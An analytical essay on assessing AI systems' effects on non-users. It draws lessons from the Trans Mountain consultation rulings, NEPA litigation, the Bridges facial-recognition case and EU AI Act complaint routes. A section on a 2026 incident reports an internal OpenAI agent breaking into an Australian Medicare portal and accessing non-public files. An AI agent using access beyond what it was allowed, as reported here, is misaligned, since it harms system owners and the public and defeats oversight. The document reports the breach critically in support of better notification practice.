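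A record of what people said can be accurate and still contain hardly any replies. The Trans Mountain pipeline carries oil about 1,150 kilometres from Edmonton to the coast near Vancouver. In 2013 its owner applied to build a second line, which would raise capacity from 300,000 to 890,000 barrels a day and the number of tankers loading at the terminal from about five a month to 34. First Nations along the route feared leaks on land and spills at sea. They have a constitutional right to consultation when the government plans something that may harm their rights. Affected non-users of an AI system, such as passers-by and neighbours, don't have that right, but the courts' account of what went wrong with the consultation applies to them too.

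The National Energy Board, then the federal regulator, recommended approval in May 2016. Officials held a last round of talks with First Nations, and the cabinet approved the project that November. Several First Nations, the cities of Vancouver and Burnaby, and two environmental groups went to court.

The Federal Court of Appeal quashed the approval in August 2018. Dawson (2018), who wrote the ruling, found two serious errors. The regulator had left the tankers out of the project it assessed, although it expected them to significantly harm a population of killer whales. The government had also fallen well short of its duty in the last round of consultation.

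Much of that consultation was good. Officials acted in good faith, offered funding, sent each group draft notes of its meetings to correct, and wrote a separate appendix on each group's concerns. But they mostly saw their job as listening, recording and passing concerns on to ministers. The Coldwater Indian Band worried about the aquifer that supplies its drinking water and strongly preferred a route further west. Officials told Coldwater that they would need to record the issue carefully. At a later meeting, Coldwater asked what the point of consultation was if the cabinet would only get a summary report.

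Dawson gave three reasons for the failure. The officials in the meetings had no authority to discuss solutions. They treated the regulator's findings as settled, even though the First Nations disputed those findings. They also wrongly believed that the cabinet could not add conditions beyond those the regulator had recommended. In addition, the government told the groups only two weeks before their final responses were due that it did not expect a high impact on their rights.

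The court ordered the government to repeat only the last round of consultation. Most of the concerns were specific, and Dawson thought officials with a proper mandate could well have dealt with them by the original deadline. The government lost far more time repeating the round than it would have spent answering people the first time.

The new round began in October 2018, overseen by Frank Iacobucci, a retired Supreme Court judge. Senior officials led the teams, which could now agree to changes. The government invited 129 Indigenous groups. For Coldwater, it set a deadline for a study of the aquifer and required the company to examine whether the western route was feasible. The company, rather than Coldwater, would have to show which route was best. The cabinet approved the project again in June 2019, with amended conditions.

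Coldwater and three other applicants challenged the second approval, and the Federal Court of Appeal (2020) dismissed their case. The court asked whether the cabinet could reasonably conclude that the new talks had fixed the earlier flaws, not whether the talks could have been longer or better. More than 120 of the 129 groups supported the project or did not oppose it. The court held that consultation gives nobody a veto, but that officials may reject a concern "only after informed reflection and for good reason".

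The judges criticized Coldwater for beginning to doubt the western route once the company showed willingness to consider it, and then arguing that there might be no safe route at all. They compared this to seeking a veto. Coldwater reasonably answered that nobody had finished studying the aquifer, so nobody could yet know which route was safe. The court left that question to the regulator's later hearing on the detailed route.

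A critique on Indigenous Watchdog argues that the 2020 ruling reduced the duty to consult to "a procedural duty to provide reasons", because the court relied on the cabinet's own account of the consultation. The government owned the pipeline by then, but the court found no evidence that ownership had influenced the decision, and said the applicants' detailed objections would have failed even under stricter review. This answers part of the criticism, but a government still has a considerable advantage over the people it consulted when it judges its own consultation and the courts defer to its judgement.

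### Signs that a consultation can't change anything

Fasken (2018), a Canadian law firm, drew practical lessons from the first ruling: don't limit what people may discuss, don't rush, respond to every point, and keep a record that matches what happened. The case also suggests some warning signs that a participant can look for while a consultation is still going on:

- Nobody in the room can agree to a change, or say who could and when that person will reply.
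- The organisers treat an earlier finding as closed when it is the thing people dispute. A police force does this if it answers every question about false alerts by citing the vendor's test.
- The organisers say they have no power to change the terms, but haven't checked.
- People learn what the assessor has concluded about them too late to respond.
- The replies are so general that they would fit any objection.

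The reasons organisers give for their decisions after a consultation are better evidence of whether they listened than the number of changes they make. They may have listened and changed nothing because the plan was sound or the objections were mistaken. And if they did change something, it may have been a small concession that they had planned all along.

Before the first meeting, the organisers could write down what they can still change and who would approve each change. If they can't change anything, they should send out a leaflet instead of asking people to attend a meeting.

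### How adding up effects decides who counts

Sometimes the honest reply to an objection is that it is correct but other effects outweigh it. Whether they do depends on how the assessor combines the effects.

Suppose the navigation app's shortcut saves 20,000 drivers 1.5 minutes a day each, but makes 750 residents each wait an extra 10 minutes a day to leave their driveways and cross the road. These figures are invented.

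- Drivers gain 20,000 × 1.5 = 30,000 minutes, or 500 hours a day.
- Residents lose 750 × 10 = 7,500 minutes, or 125 hours a day.

The company's data covers only drivers, so it shows a gain of 500 hours. Including the residents reduces the gain to 375 hours, but the update still looks like a clear success. An assessor can therefore find the non-users, consult them and measure their losses correctly, and then use a rule under which none of this affects the decision.

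Per person, though, each resident loses almost seven times as much time as each driver gains. An assessor could give the residents' minutes extra weight, but they would have to count four times as much as the drivers' (500 ÷ 125) for the two sides to balance. Two reasons for giving them some extra weight are that the residents didn't choose the app and that a driver may not notice saving 90 seconds. But there is no agreed weight, and an assessor who is free to choose one can get any result.

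Comparing several options helps. Suppose that keeping the app off the street during the school run would reduce the drivers' saving to 1 minute each and the residents' loss to 4 minutes.

| Option | Drivers gain | Residents lose | Net gain | Loss per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update as planned | 500 hours | 125 hours | 375 hours | 10 minutes |
| Update, except during the school run | 333 hours | 50 hours | 283 hours | 4 minutes |
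| No update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that maximises the total benefit favours the update as planned. A rule that minimises the largest loss to any one person favours no update, and would block almost any change, because most changes leave somebody worse off. It also treats the present situation as fair, which disadvantages the residents of the main road, who already live with the traffic.

A third possibility is a limit, for example that no group may lose more than five minutes per person a day. This rules out the update as planned, and the assessor can then choose the remaining option with the highest total, which is the update with the school-run exception. The limit lowers the total by about 92 hours a day (375 − 283), and the company should publish that figure too, so that drivers can object.

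A limit protects a group only if the assessor checks that group separately. Under the planned update, perhaps 700 residents lose 8 minutes each and the 50 who live nearest the junction lose 38. The average for the street is still 10 minutes, so the street as a whole would be within a 15-minute limit, even though the 50 people by the junction lose more than twice that.

### Rating each right on its own

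Minutes can be added together, but it is harder to say how many would balance a wrongful arrest or an injured child. One way to avoid this comparison is to assess each kind of harm separately, as in the May 2026 advice for EU-funded researchers that Mantelero prepared for the European Commission's research department.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that researchers using this method rate the risk to each fundamental right as low, medium, high or very high. They consider the harm's likelihood and severity, the number of people exposed to it and the chances of repairing the damage. They don't convert the ratings into a number or average them across rights, whereas Canada's questionnaire produces a single score.

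Averaging ratings across rights could hide a serious problem that separate ratings would show. If an assessor counts "low" as 1 and "very high" as 4, a system rated "low" on five rights and "very high" on a sixth averages 1.5, halfway between "low" and "medium".

Rijo reports that the advice also finds that data protection assessments pay limited attention to other rights. This supports EDRi's worry about using them in place of a FRIA.

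However, a rating for a single right can still combine different groups of people. If one rating for the right to private life covers both the users of a camera system and the passers-by, it may hide a severe effect on a few of them. The rating also depends partly on the number of people affected, so a grave harm to fifty people could be rated lower than it deserves. Assessors can avoid both problems by rating each right separately for each affected group.

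A rating of "very high" also sets no limit until somebody decides what follows from it. The main argument for firm limits is that, if benefits and harms are added together, the benefits to enough users can justify almost any harm to a few outsiders. Affected non-users are often those outsiders, and they may get none of the benefit.

The main argument against rigid limits is that they are arbitrary near the cutoff, since a loss of 4.9 minutes passes and a loss of 5.1 fails. A limit for each company also misses cumulative effects, such as the combined traffic from several apps. A rigid limit could block a system that helps people who are much worse off, such as patients waiting for an ambulance. European law mostly avoids absolute limits and lets governments interfere with many rights if doing so is necessary and proportionate.

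It seems best to set limits on serious harms, and to compare totals only among the options that stay within them. The assessor should agree on the limits with the affected groups before anyone sees the forecasts. Otherwise the company will be tempted to choose a limit that its preferred option meets.

### Audits of environmental forecasts

All of these calculations depend on forecasts, and environmental researchers have checked how accurate such forecasts are. *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), by Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher, compared 239 forecasts from 29 American impact statements with what happened afterwards. Few of the forecasts were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third were clearly accurate. Many were so vague that almost any outcome would have fitted them.

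Other audits found similar problems. In 1984 Ronald Bisset examined 791 predictions about four British developments and could test only 77 of them, of which 57 were probably accurate. In 1991 Ralf Buckley found that Australian predictions precise enough to test had an average accuracy of 44%, where 100% would be an exact match, and were less accurate where the harm turned out worse than expected. These studies are old and could cover only projects where somebody had kept measurements, so they show that measurements were scarce but don't give a reliable error rate for assessments in general.

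Monitoring is easy to neglect because the decision has already been made. The 1978 NEPA regulations recommended monitoring in important cases but created no general duty to do it. By the time a motorway opens, the team that wrote the study has moved to other work and its budget has run out. The agency gains little by discovering that its noise barriers don't work. Sometimes nobody measured the noise before construction, so there is nothing to compare the new level with.

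Assessors can prevent some of this by writing forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong. "Some increase in traffic" is too vague to test, so an assessment could instead forecast "no more than 200 extra cars an hour at the school crossing on school mornings, as counted by the council in the first October after launch". The council would also need to count the cars before launch. The company should state in advance what it will do if the forecast is wrong, such as removing the street from the app's routes until it finds a solution.

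### Software that keeps changing

Unlike a motorway, a navigation app may change every fortnight. Mehta and colleagues favour a form called a Reward Report, in which designers record what they expect a system to do and log every later change. They acknowledge that the form doesn't track performance over time. It would also help non-users if designers noted in each log entry whether the change affects who bears the consequences. If it does, somebody should repeat the traffic count.

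Unlike a motorway, software can also be switched off, so the company could allow the shortcut in alternate weeks for two months and compare the traffic. Residents should get notice of such a trial. It would work less well for slow effects, such as people gradually avoiding a street with police cameras, but for traffic it would provide better evidence than most of the environmental audits had.

### Complaints from people with no account

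Measurements only cover effects somebody thought to measure, so people also need a way to report other effects. Many complaint forms start by asking for a login or a reference number, which affected non-users don't have. A form for them should ask where and when something happened. With a place and time, a police force can look for a matching camera alert, and a navigation company can check where it was sending drivers.

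The address for complaints should be on the sign beneath the camera or on the council's page about the street, because non-users have no reason to open the company's app. People who are afraid of the police should be able to complain through a charity or a regulator. The organisation should publish how many complaints it received for each place and what it did about them.

Complaints show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because confident people with free time complain more. The organisation could also write to a random sample of nearby addresses once a year. This costs little and reaches people who would never look for a complaint form.

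### The Medicare portal breach

Sometimes only the company knows that something has gone wrong, and affected people depend on it to tell them. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses documents that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

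| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the first time staff noticed it | About 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | Nine days |

OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff found it during a daily check of the inbox. The public learned of the breach in late September, about fourteen weeks after it happened. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

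OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or other personal information, so there is no known harm to individual patients. But people who rely on Medicare had no dealings with the agent, and an assessor could hardly have listed them as affected, because nobody meant the agent to enter the portal. Assessments of agents that can act on outside systems therefore need a plan for finding and informing people nobody expected the agent to affect, as well as a list of affected groups.

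A notification deadline would have solved only part of the problem. The GDPR gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator after becoming aware of it. If a similar rule had covered all breaches by AI agents, and the 72 hours had started on 12 August, the latest date for OpenAI's internal record, the warning would have come by mid-August, still eight weeks after the event. Most of the delay came before OpenAI had noticed anything. Companies therefore also need a deadline, preferably of days, for checking what their agents did on other people's systems.

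The warning must then reach someone who can act on it. A company that emails a public inbox should ask for confirmation, and phone if none arrives by the next working day. The agency should decide in advance who will inform the public. In this case Services Australia was the obvious choice, because many patients would reasonably delete an email about their health records from an AI company they had never dealt with.

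## Challenging an assessment in court

An assessor can leave out a group or dismiss its objections with little consequence unless someone outside can make the assessor redo the assessment. Judges took on that role in American environmental law, although Congress never clearly gave it to them.

### How NEPA became enforceable

NEPA contains no right to sue. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports that Congress never mentioned court review of environmental studies when it debated the bill. The early impact statements were short. Most of the 423 that state highway departments drafted between June and August 1971 had fewer than 15 pages.

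People sue under a different law, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets someone harmed by a federal agency's action ask a court to review it. *Calvert Cliffs*, decided in July 1971, showed how much such a suit could achieve. Environmental groups were opposing a nuclear power station on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. Under the Atomic Energy Commission's rules, an environmental report accompanied each licence application, but the board that heard the application could ignore the report unless someone raised an objection. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the rules, holding that agencies must consider environmental effects "to the fullest extent possible" and that Congress had not meant the National Environmental Policy Act to be "a paper tiger". This helped people who don't know that a project affects them, because the commission's duty no longer depended on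 anyone objecting.

Other courts went further. Earlier in 1971, a judge in Arkansas had stopped work on a partly built dam because the army's engineers had not properly studied the alternatives. By March 1973, people had filed 363 NEPA lawsuits, and judges had issued 51 injunctions (orders to stop).

Judges could make an agency follow NEPA's procedure but could not dictate its decision. The Supreme Court settled this in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort that threatened a herd of mule deer in Washington State. A lower court had ruled that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for limiting the damage before it issued a permit. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that NEPA "does not mandate particular results" (quoted in Ruple and Race, *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, 2020). Under this ruling, the Forest Service could have approved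 the resort even after disclosing that it expected to lose the entire herd.

People who win a NEPA case therefore usually get a better study and some delay, after which the agency may make the same decision again. The delay can help them more than the study, because in the meantime budgets run out, prices rise, and the politician who championed the project may lose an election.

### Who can show harm

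American federal courts hear a case only if the person bringing it has standing, which means that the defendant has harmed that person, or soon will, and that the court can do something about it. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court required the harm to be "concrete and particularized" and "actual or imminent". Two members of Defenders of Wildlife had travelled abroad to see endangered animals and hoped to go back, but they had no definite plans, so the Court ruled that the group lacked standing.

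The Court made it easier to sue over procedural violations. Someone who lives beside a planned dam can sue over a missing impact statement if she shows that the dam would harm her. She doesn't have to prove that a proper statement would have stopped the dam.

This rule is easier to meet for affected non-users who are harmed where they live. The residents of Boxtown could point to exhaust, and residents of a street full of diverted cars could point to noise. The rule is much harder to meet for people whom a system only observes. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government was intercepting their calls with foreign contacts. They lost because they couldn't show that it had intercepted any or was about to. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of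 terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent 1,853 of those files to other businesses, and the Supreme Court let those people claim damages for the false label. The other 6,332 had no standing to claim them, because a false label in a file that hadn't been sent to a business had not concretely harmed them.

A passer-by whose face a camera scans and then deletes seems to be in a similar position to the 6,332 class members in TransUnion v. Ramirez, who lacked standing to seek damages over inaccurate credit files that were never sent to third parties. Her lawyer could answer that American law has long treated some intrusions on privacy as harmful in themselves, but a judge might reply that this doesn't cover someone walking down a public street.

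### Seven County and the limit on distant effects

The Supreme Court considerably narrowed the scope of NEPA cases in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* on 29 May 2025. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The board held six public meetings, reviewed over 1,900 comments and wrote a 3,600-page impact statement, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that campaigns for a narrower NEPA. A Colorado county and several environmental groups objected that the board had not properly studied how the railway would increase drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court agreed in 2023, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0.

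Under the ruling, courts should defer to an agency's decisions about scope, alternatives and detail as long as these fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness", as Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA* explains. A court need not always cancel an approval while the agency corrects a flawed review, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

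The rest of the ruling limits which effects an agency must consider. An agency need not study the effects of other projects separate from its own in time or place. Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide "Substantial Deference" to Agencies* (2025) adds that courts must generally accept an agency's choice to leave out effects of conduct it has no authority to regulate. A project's own effects still count if they reach other places, as when pollution flows down a river. Three of the eight justices would have decided the case on the narrower ground that the board had no authority to reject a railway because of what others did with the oil.

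In this case, the people most like affected non-users live beside refineries on the Gulf Coast, more than a thousand miles from the track. There is a fair argument for leaving them out, since other agencies, not the board, regulate refineries, and a study that followed every barrel of oil would never end. But the argument is weaker if those agencies' own assessments are poor.

An equivalent limit on AI assessments would leave out some non-users but not others. A navigation company would still have to study the extra cars on a shortcut, even in the next town, because its own app sends them there. A police force would still have to study the stops that follow its cameras' alerts. But a council that rents a chatbot could ignore the neighbours of the data centre that runs it, since a separate company built the centre elsewhere. A company that provides a general-purpose model could ignore tenants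 whom landlords reject with the model's help, because each landlord's use would be a separate project. Article 27 doesn't require private landlords to study that use either.

A better limit would depend on what the assessor can change. The council can't redesign a data centre, but it can choose a supplier that uses cleaner power. The provider can't supervise every landlord, but it can forbid some uses in its terms. This limit is similar to the part of *Seven County* about authority, and it would make distance much less important.

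The deference may do more damage than the limit. In 2023, Bennon and Wilson described judges as deferential about the subjects an agency had studied and far less so about those it had left out. Non-users tend to be left out, and agencies now get much of the same deference when they decide whom or what to omit.

### How often people sue, and who wins

Supporters and critics of NEPA cite figures that seem hard to reconcile. Among the supporters, Ruple and Race used government surveys of lawsuits, while Adelman and Glicksman studied court opinions in *Presidential and Judicial Politics in Environmental Litigation* (2018). Bennon and Wilson, who are more critical, followed large transport and energy projects. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants faster permits, published *Understanding NEPA Litigation* in 2024 and a larger study, *The Procedural Hangover*, in 2025.

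| Study | Sample | Share challenged | Who won | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | 1,499 lawsuits, 2001–2013 | About 0.2% of all NEPA decisions; 16% of final impact statements led to a ruling on their adequacy | Government won 63%, lost 19%; the rest mostly settled | No figure of their own |
| Adelman and Glicksman | 1,572 trial-court and 656 appeal opinions, 2001–2015 | About 20% of impact statements | Environmental groups won 35% of trial-court cases; other plaintiffs won 16% | Median of 23 months in court |
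| Bennon and Wilson | 355 large projects with a final impact statement, 2010–2018 | 28% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Breakthrough Institute, 2024 | 387 appeals, 2013–2022 | Not measured | Agencies won about 80% | Average of 4.2 years from the published review to the end of the appeal |
| Breakthrough Institute, 2025 | Over 1,400 trial-court and appeal cases | Not measured | 26% of rulings found a flaw and ordered a remedy | Median of 19 months in court |

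The share of assessments challenged in court depends mostly on which decisions are counted. Ruple and Race divided about 115 lawsuits a year by an estimated 51,000 decisions a year, which gives about 0.2%. Around 95% of those decisions are "categorical exclusions", in which an agency notes that a routine type of action needs no study. The share rises to 16% if only full impact statements count, and that leaves out cases that were settled or withdrawn before a ruling. Bennon and Wilson found a share of 28%, but they looked only at big infrastructure projects and included both those cases and suits under other laws. These figures can all be right, but the 28% is the most relevant to someone who lives beside a planned motorway.

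Figures for narrower categories are less reliable. Bennon and Wilson found lawsuits over 64% of solar projects and 38% of wind projects, but they studied only 22 solar and 13 wind projects. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, covers larger power projects from 2009 to 2023 and shows the opposite pattern, with challenges to nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects.

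The reported success rates agree more than they seem to. Agencies win most cases, and they win more often on appeal than overall. In the newest count, by the National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP), agencies won 71% of appeals, or 81% including partial victories. The sources disagree about what this means. The Breakthrough Institute concludes that lawsuits mostly cause delay, because judges usually uphold the agency. Adelman and Glicksman point out that environmental groups win about twice as often as other plaintiffs, and infer that these groups choose cases on their merits.

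Neither conclusion follows, because success rates are weak evidence of whether lawsuits have merit, as the environmental lawyer Eric Biber argues in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025). This is partly because the cases that reach a reported ruling aren't a fair sample of all disputes. Biber is criticizing the Breakthrough Institute, but his argument also weakens the supporters' inference, since a group with a strong case can also want the delay. He adds that the threat of a lawsuit may make projects better or worse even when nobody sues. The Foundation for American Innovation, which wants to reform permitting, accepts the supporters' data and reads it as evidence for reform.

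The figures on time need the most care. The 4.2-year figure covers only cases that went to appeal, which are slower, and it counts from when the agency publishes its review, before anyone has sued. The two medians, 19 and 23 months, measure time in court, which isn't the same as delay because work can continue during a lawsuit unless a judge stops it. Ruple and Race counted 128 temporary orders to stop work in thirteen years. Investors may hold back their money even without an order, but none of these studies measures how often.

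The Breakthrough Institute's main example shows how hard it is to tell how much harm a lawsuit did. In 2012 the US Forest Service approved the Smokey Project, which would have thinned and deliberately burned about 7,000 acres of Californian forest to reduce the risk of wildfire. An environmental group sued in 2013 to protect the northern spotted owl. In February 2017 a judge ruled that the agency had not looked hard enough at the owl's habitat, and stopped the work. The agency added the missing information, the judge lifted the order in March 2018, and an appeals court ruled for the agency in June 2019. In 2020 the largest fire in California's history burned the whole area.

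The Breakthrough Institute admits that nobody can tell how much difference the project would have made. By its account, the fire also came more than two years after the order ended. The judge had found a real gap in the study, so this was a poor example of a baseless lawsuit. But the ruling on one species of owl took three and a half years, which is a very long wait.

Most people who sue belong to an organisation. Environmental groups brought about two-thirds of the cases that Adelman and Glicksman studied, with local groups bringing roughly twice as many as national ones. Businesses brought 7%. Fewer than 6% of the rulings in the 2025 Breakthrough study involved a claim about environmental justice, the burden of pollution on poor or minority communities. The courts have therefore been more useful for protecting forests than neighbourhoods like Boxtown. Adelman and Glicksman also estimate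 that plaintiffs in trial courts were almost twice as likely to win before a judge appointed by a Democratic president as before one appointed by a Republican.

### Do lawsuits make documents longer?

Impact statements are much longer than the fifteen-page ones of 1971, and critics blame fear of lawsuits. This explanation is plausible, because a cautious agency will include everything if judges forgive a weak analysis more readily than a missing one. Opponents then look for something the agency missed. Bennon and Wilson call this "a game of 'cat and mouse'", and agency staff call their part in it litigation-proofing.

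Three studies support the claim. An early study found that the army's engineers spent more than twice the effort on statements for controversial projects, and more than average in districts that had already faced lawsuits. In a 2010 survey, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above the likely environmental effects when deciding whether a project needed a full statement. Bennon and Wilson found that agencies had more often written a supplementary statement for projects that ended up in court, which suggests that they expected the lawsuits.

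Another possible explanation for all of this is that controversial projects are often complicated ones with serious effects, which would need longer studies even if nobody could sue. Bennon and Wilson also found that new highways spent 9.6 years in review and drew lawsuits in 26% of cases, while solar projects spent 2.4 years and drew them in 64%. They think that public agencies are able to litigation-proof their reviews, while private investors would rather risk a lawsuit and get an answer. But highways and solar farms differ in many other ways. Ruple and Race noticed that quicker agencies also seemed to face more lawsuits, but they had figures for only eight agencies and the result was not statistically significant.

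Fear of lawsuits probably lengthens documents, though nobody knows by how much. In a long document, effects on non-users can be overlooked. A farmer's well may be in the record on page 2,900, but the official who makes the decision may never read that far.

At present, an official who fills in a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) has little reason to worry about a court challenge, and can describe the people affected simply as "members of the public". But if courts began to cancel assessments for every missing group, officials would soon paste in long lists of groups without studying any of them. To avoid both problems, a law could let people sue over an omission only if somebody had raised it during the consultation, or if it was so obvious that nobody should have needed to point it out.

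### The Bridges case

Ed Bridges brought the clearest court test of an AI assessment so far, over South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The force used the technology about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events, according to Doyle Clayton's *Court of Appeal* (2020). It compared passers-by with a watchlist that included people wanted on warrants and people suspected of crimes, but not Bridges. New Law Journal's *Surveillance technology unlawful* (2020) reported that the cameras scanned him while he was Christmas shopping in Cardiff in December 2017, and again at a protest against the arms trade in March 2018.

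The software deleted any face that matched nobody, so there was no record of either scan. In an American federal court, the missing record could have ended the case. In Britain, the police did not dispute that their cameras had recorded Bridges, and he went ahead with the support of the civil rights group Liberty.

Bridges lost at first. In 2019 the High Court found that the scanning interfered with the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but that the interference was justified. The force's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) "just about passed muster", according to *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*, a post on Panopticon, a blog by information lawyers.

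The higher court disagreed in August 2020, in the Court of Appeal's *R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020). It upheld three of the five grounds of appeal:

- The legal rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The interference was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 requires.
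- The DPIA was deficient. The force had written it on the basis that the scanning did not breach Article 8. Because the rules did breach it, the assessment had not properly weighed the risks to people's rights or set out measures to deal with them.
- The force had not met its duty to consider equality. It had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not release details of its training data, but the court held that this did not excuse the police.

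*R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales* (Tomlinson, 2020) describes the case as the first successful legal challenge to facial recognition. The case affected how assessments need to be written. Gowling WLG's *What do organisations thinking of using facial recognition software need to do* (2020) advises that any data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for facial recognition should now assume that the technology engages the right to privacy and will probably infringe it. A police force therefore takes a legal risk if its DPIA briefly dismisses the concerns of passers-by.

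But Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) rightly calls the ruling a narrow victory. The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully but did not ban the technology. It also agreed with the High Court that scanning Bridges had been proportionate, as SCL's *South Wales Police use of facial recognition technology was proportionate* (2020) emphasises. South Wales Police rewrote its policies and was scanning crowds again by 2023, including at a Beyoncé concert in Cardiff.

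The ruling on the DPIA is also less useful to other non-users than it looks, because the assessment failed over a legal mistake. The court did not decide how hard an assessor must search for affected people, nor did it say that the force should have asked shoppers for their views. If the rules on watchlists had been tighter, the court might have accepted much the same document.

The part of the judgment on proportionality is worse for affected non-users. Bridges argued that the court should consider everyone the cameras had scanned, perhaps half a million people. The judges replied that the effect on each person was negligible and did not become weighty because many people shared it. The navigation company did the opposite when it added up ninety seconds for each of 20,000 drivers to get 500 hours. If a government adds up small benefits to the public but its courts refuse to add up small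 intrusions, the government will nearly always find that the cameras are worth using.

The equality duty may be the most valuable ground for a challenge. A British public body owes this duty in all its work, whether or not the people affected use its systems or appear in its data, and it can't hand the duty over to a vendor.

### What a non-user could do about a poor FRIA

Suppose a council in an EU country uses AI to help decide welfare claims, and its FRIA lists the claimants but not the children who depend on the money. A grandmother thinks a wrongly refused claim has left her grandson short of food. The duty to write a FRIA for such systems begins only in December 2027, so nobody can yet know how the courts will treat a case like hers, but the law already sets out her options.

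Her first difficulty is finding out what the council wrote. The public summary may not list the groups the council considered, but she could ask for the full document under her country's freedom-of-information law.

| Route | Who can use it | What it could achieve | Limit for non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act | Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act | An investigation by the market surveillance authority | No right to a result, and no deadline in the article |
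| Explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act | A person subject to a decision with significant effects | An account of the AI system's role in the decision | Excludes people harmed by a decision about somebody else |
| Complaint under the GDPR | People whose data the organisation processes | An investigation, with news of its progress within three months | Excludes people who are not in the data |
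| Collective action for consumers | Approved organisations | An order to stop, or compensation | Covers consumers' dealings with businesses |
| Case in a national court | Depends on the country | Possibly the cancellation of a decision | Cost, and national rules on standing |

Article 85 is the most open of these, because neither the grandmother nor a campaign group that complains for her needs to show that the system harmed her. She could name the missing group and say that the council has ignored point (c) of Article 27, which requires it to identify the people likely to be affected. The authority must take her complaint into account in its work, but the article doesn't oblige it to investigate her case or tell her what it decided, and she has no right of appeal under it. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a person can take a data protection authority to court for ignoring a complaint. The European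 Parliament's 2023 amendments would have put a similar right into the AI Act, but negotiators left it out.

Article 86 is stronger but narrower. The grandmother's daughter, who made the claim, can demand a clear explanation of how the system contributed to the refusal. The grandmother and the boy can't, because the decision was not about them. A shopper whom a camera scans without triggering an alert is in the same position, while one whom an officer stops because of an alert has a much better argument. A family can have the claimant ask, but this doesn't help when the claimant is afraid of the council or when nobody made a claim.

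Organisations can take some steps that individuals can't. A data protection group can complain on behalf of people in the data, and in some countries it can do so without being asked. The AI Act is also now on the list of laws that approved organisations can enforce through collective actions for consumers. Those actions may not cover welfare decisions by a council, which isn't normally acting as a business, or residents of a street used as a shortcut, who aren't the navigation company's customers. An equality body may be best placed to help the grandmother, because it can obtain the full assessment if its work requires it.

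Her remaining option is the national courts, where in some countries she would have to show that Article 27 exists to protect people like her and is not just an administrative duty the council owes to the regulator. She would have a decent argument, since the article is about the people likely to be affected and the risks to them. Court challenges are easier under environmental law. When EU governments assess a power station or a motorway, recognised environmental organisations can go to court without proving they have suffered harm. The AI Act has no such rule for organisations that represent affected people.

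### Can assessments give communities a footing in court?

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, argue that a right to sue over assessments would help people whom the courts now turn away. They start from a common definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a software developer, and a forum, such as a regulator, which can question the actor and impose consequences. They think two parties are too few, because the regulator depends on the developer for information and gradually comes to see harm in the developer's terms. In their view, the public must also be able to challenge the regulator, usually in court.

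NEPA is their model, and the choice of defendant in NEPA suits is central to their argument. Opponents of a private pipeline usually sue the federal agency that accepted the impact statement rather than the company. They need only show that the agency's decision adversely affects them, whereas suing the company would require proof of a more direct, material harm. An assessment thus gives them something definite to dispute, such as a missing effect or a method that understates one, well before anyone could prove what the pipeline had done to them.

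Most people harmed by algorithms have no effective way to challenge them in court. Metcalf and colleagues describe Black video makers who sued YouTube, believing its filters restricted their work because of their race. The company didn't have to publish how the filters worked, and the court dismissed the case without really examining them. Robert Williams could sue the Detroit police over facial recognition only because officers had arrested him. People who merely face a higher risk of a false match because of the photographs used to train the system have no such case.

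The paper's best evidence that lawsuits can broaden what an assessment covers comes from environmental justice. Early impact statements included little about whether a polluting project would go in a neighbourhood that already had several. Community groups sued over this repeatedly. They lost many of the cases, but in 1994 President Clinton ordered agencies to consider the question, and it became a normal part of impact statements. However, the order gave nobody a right to sue and depended on each president's support, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

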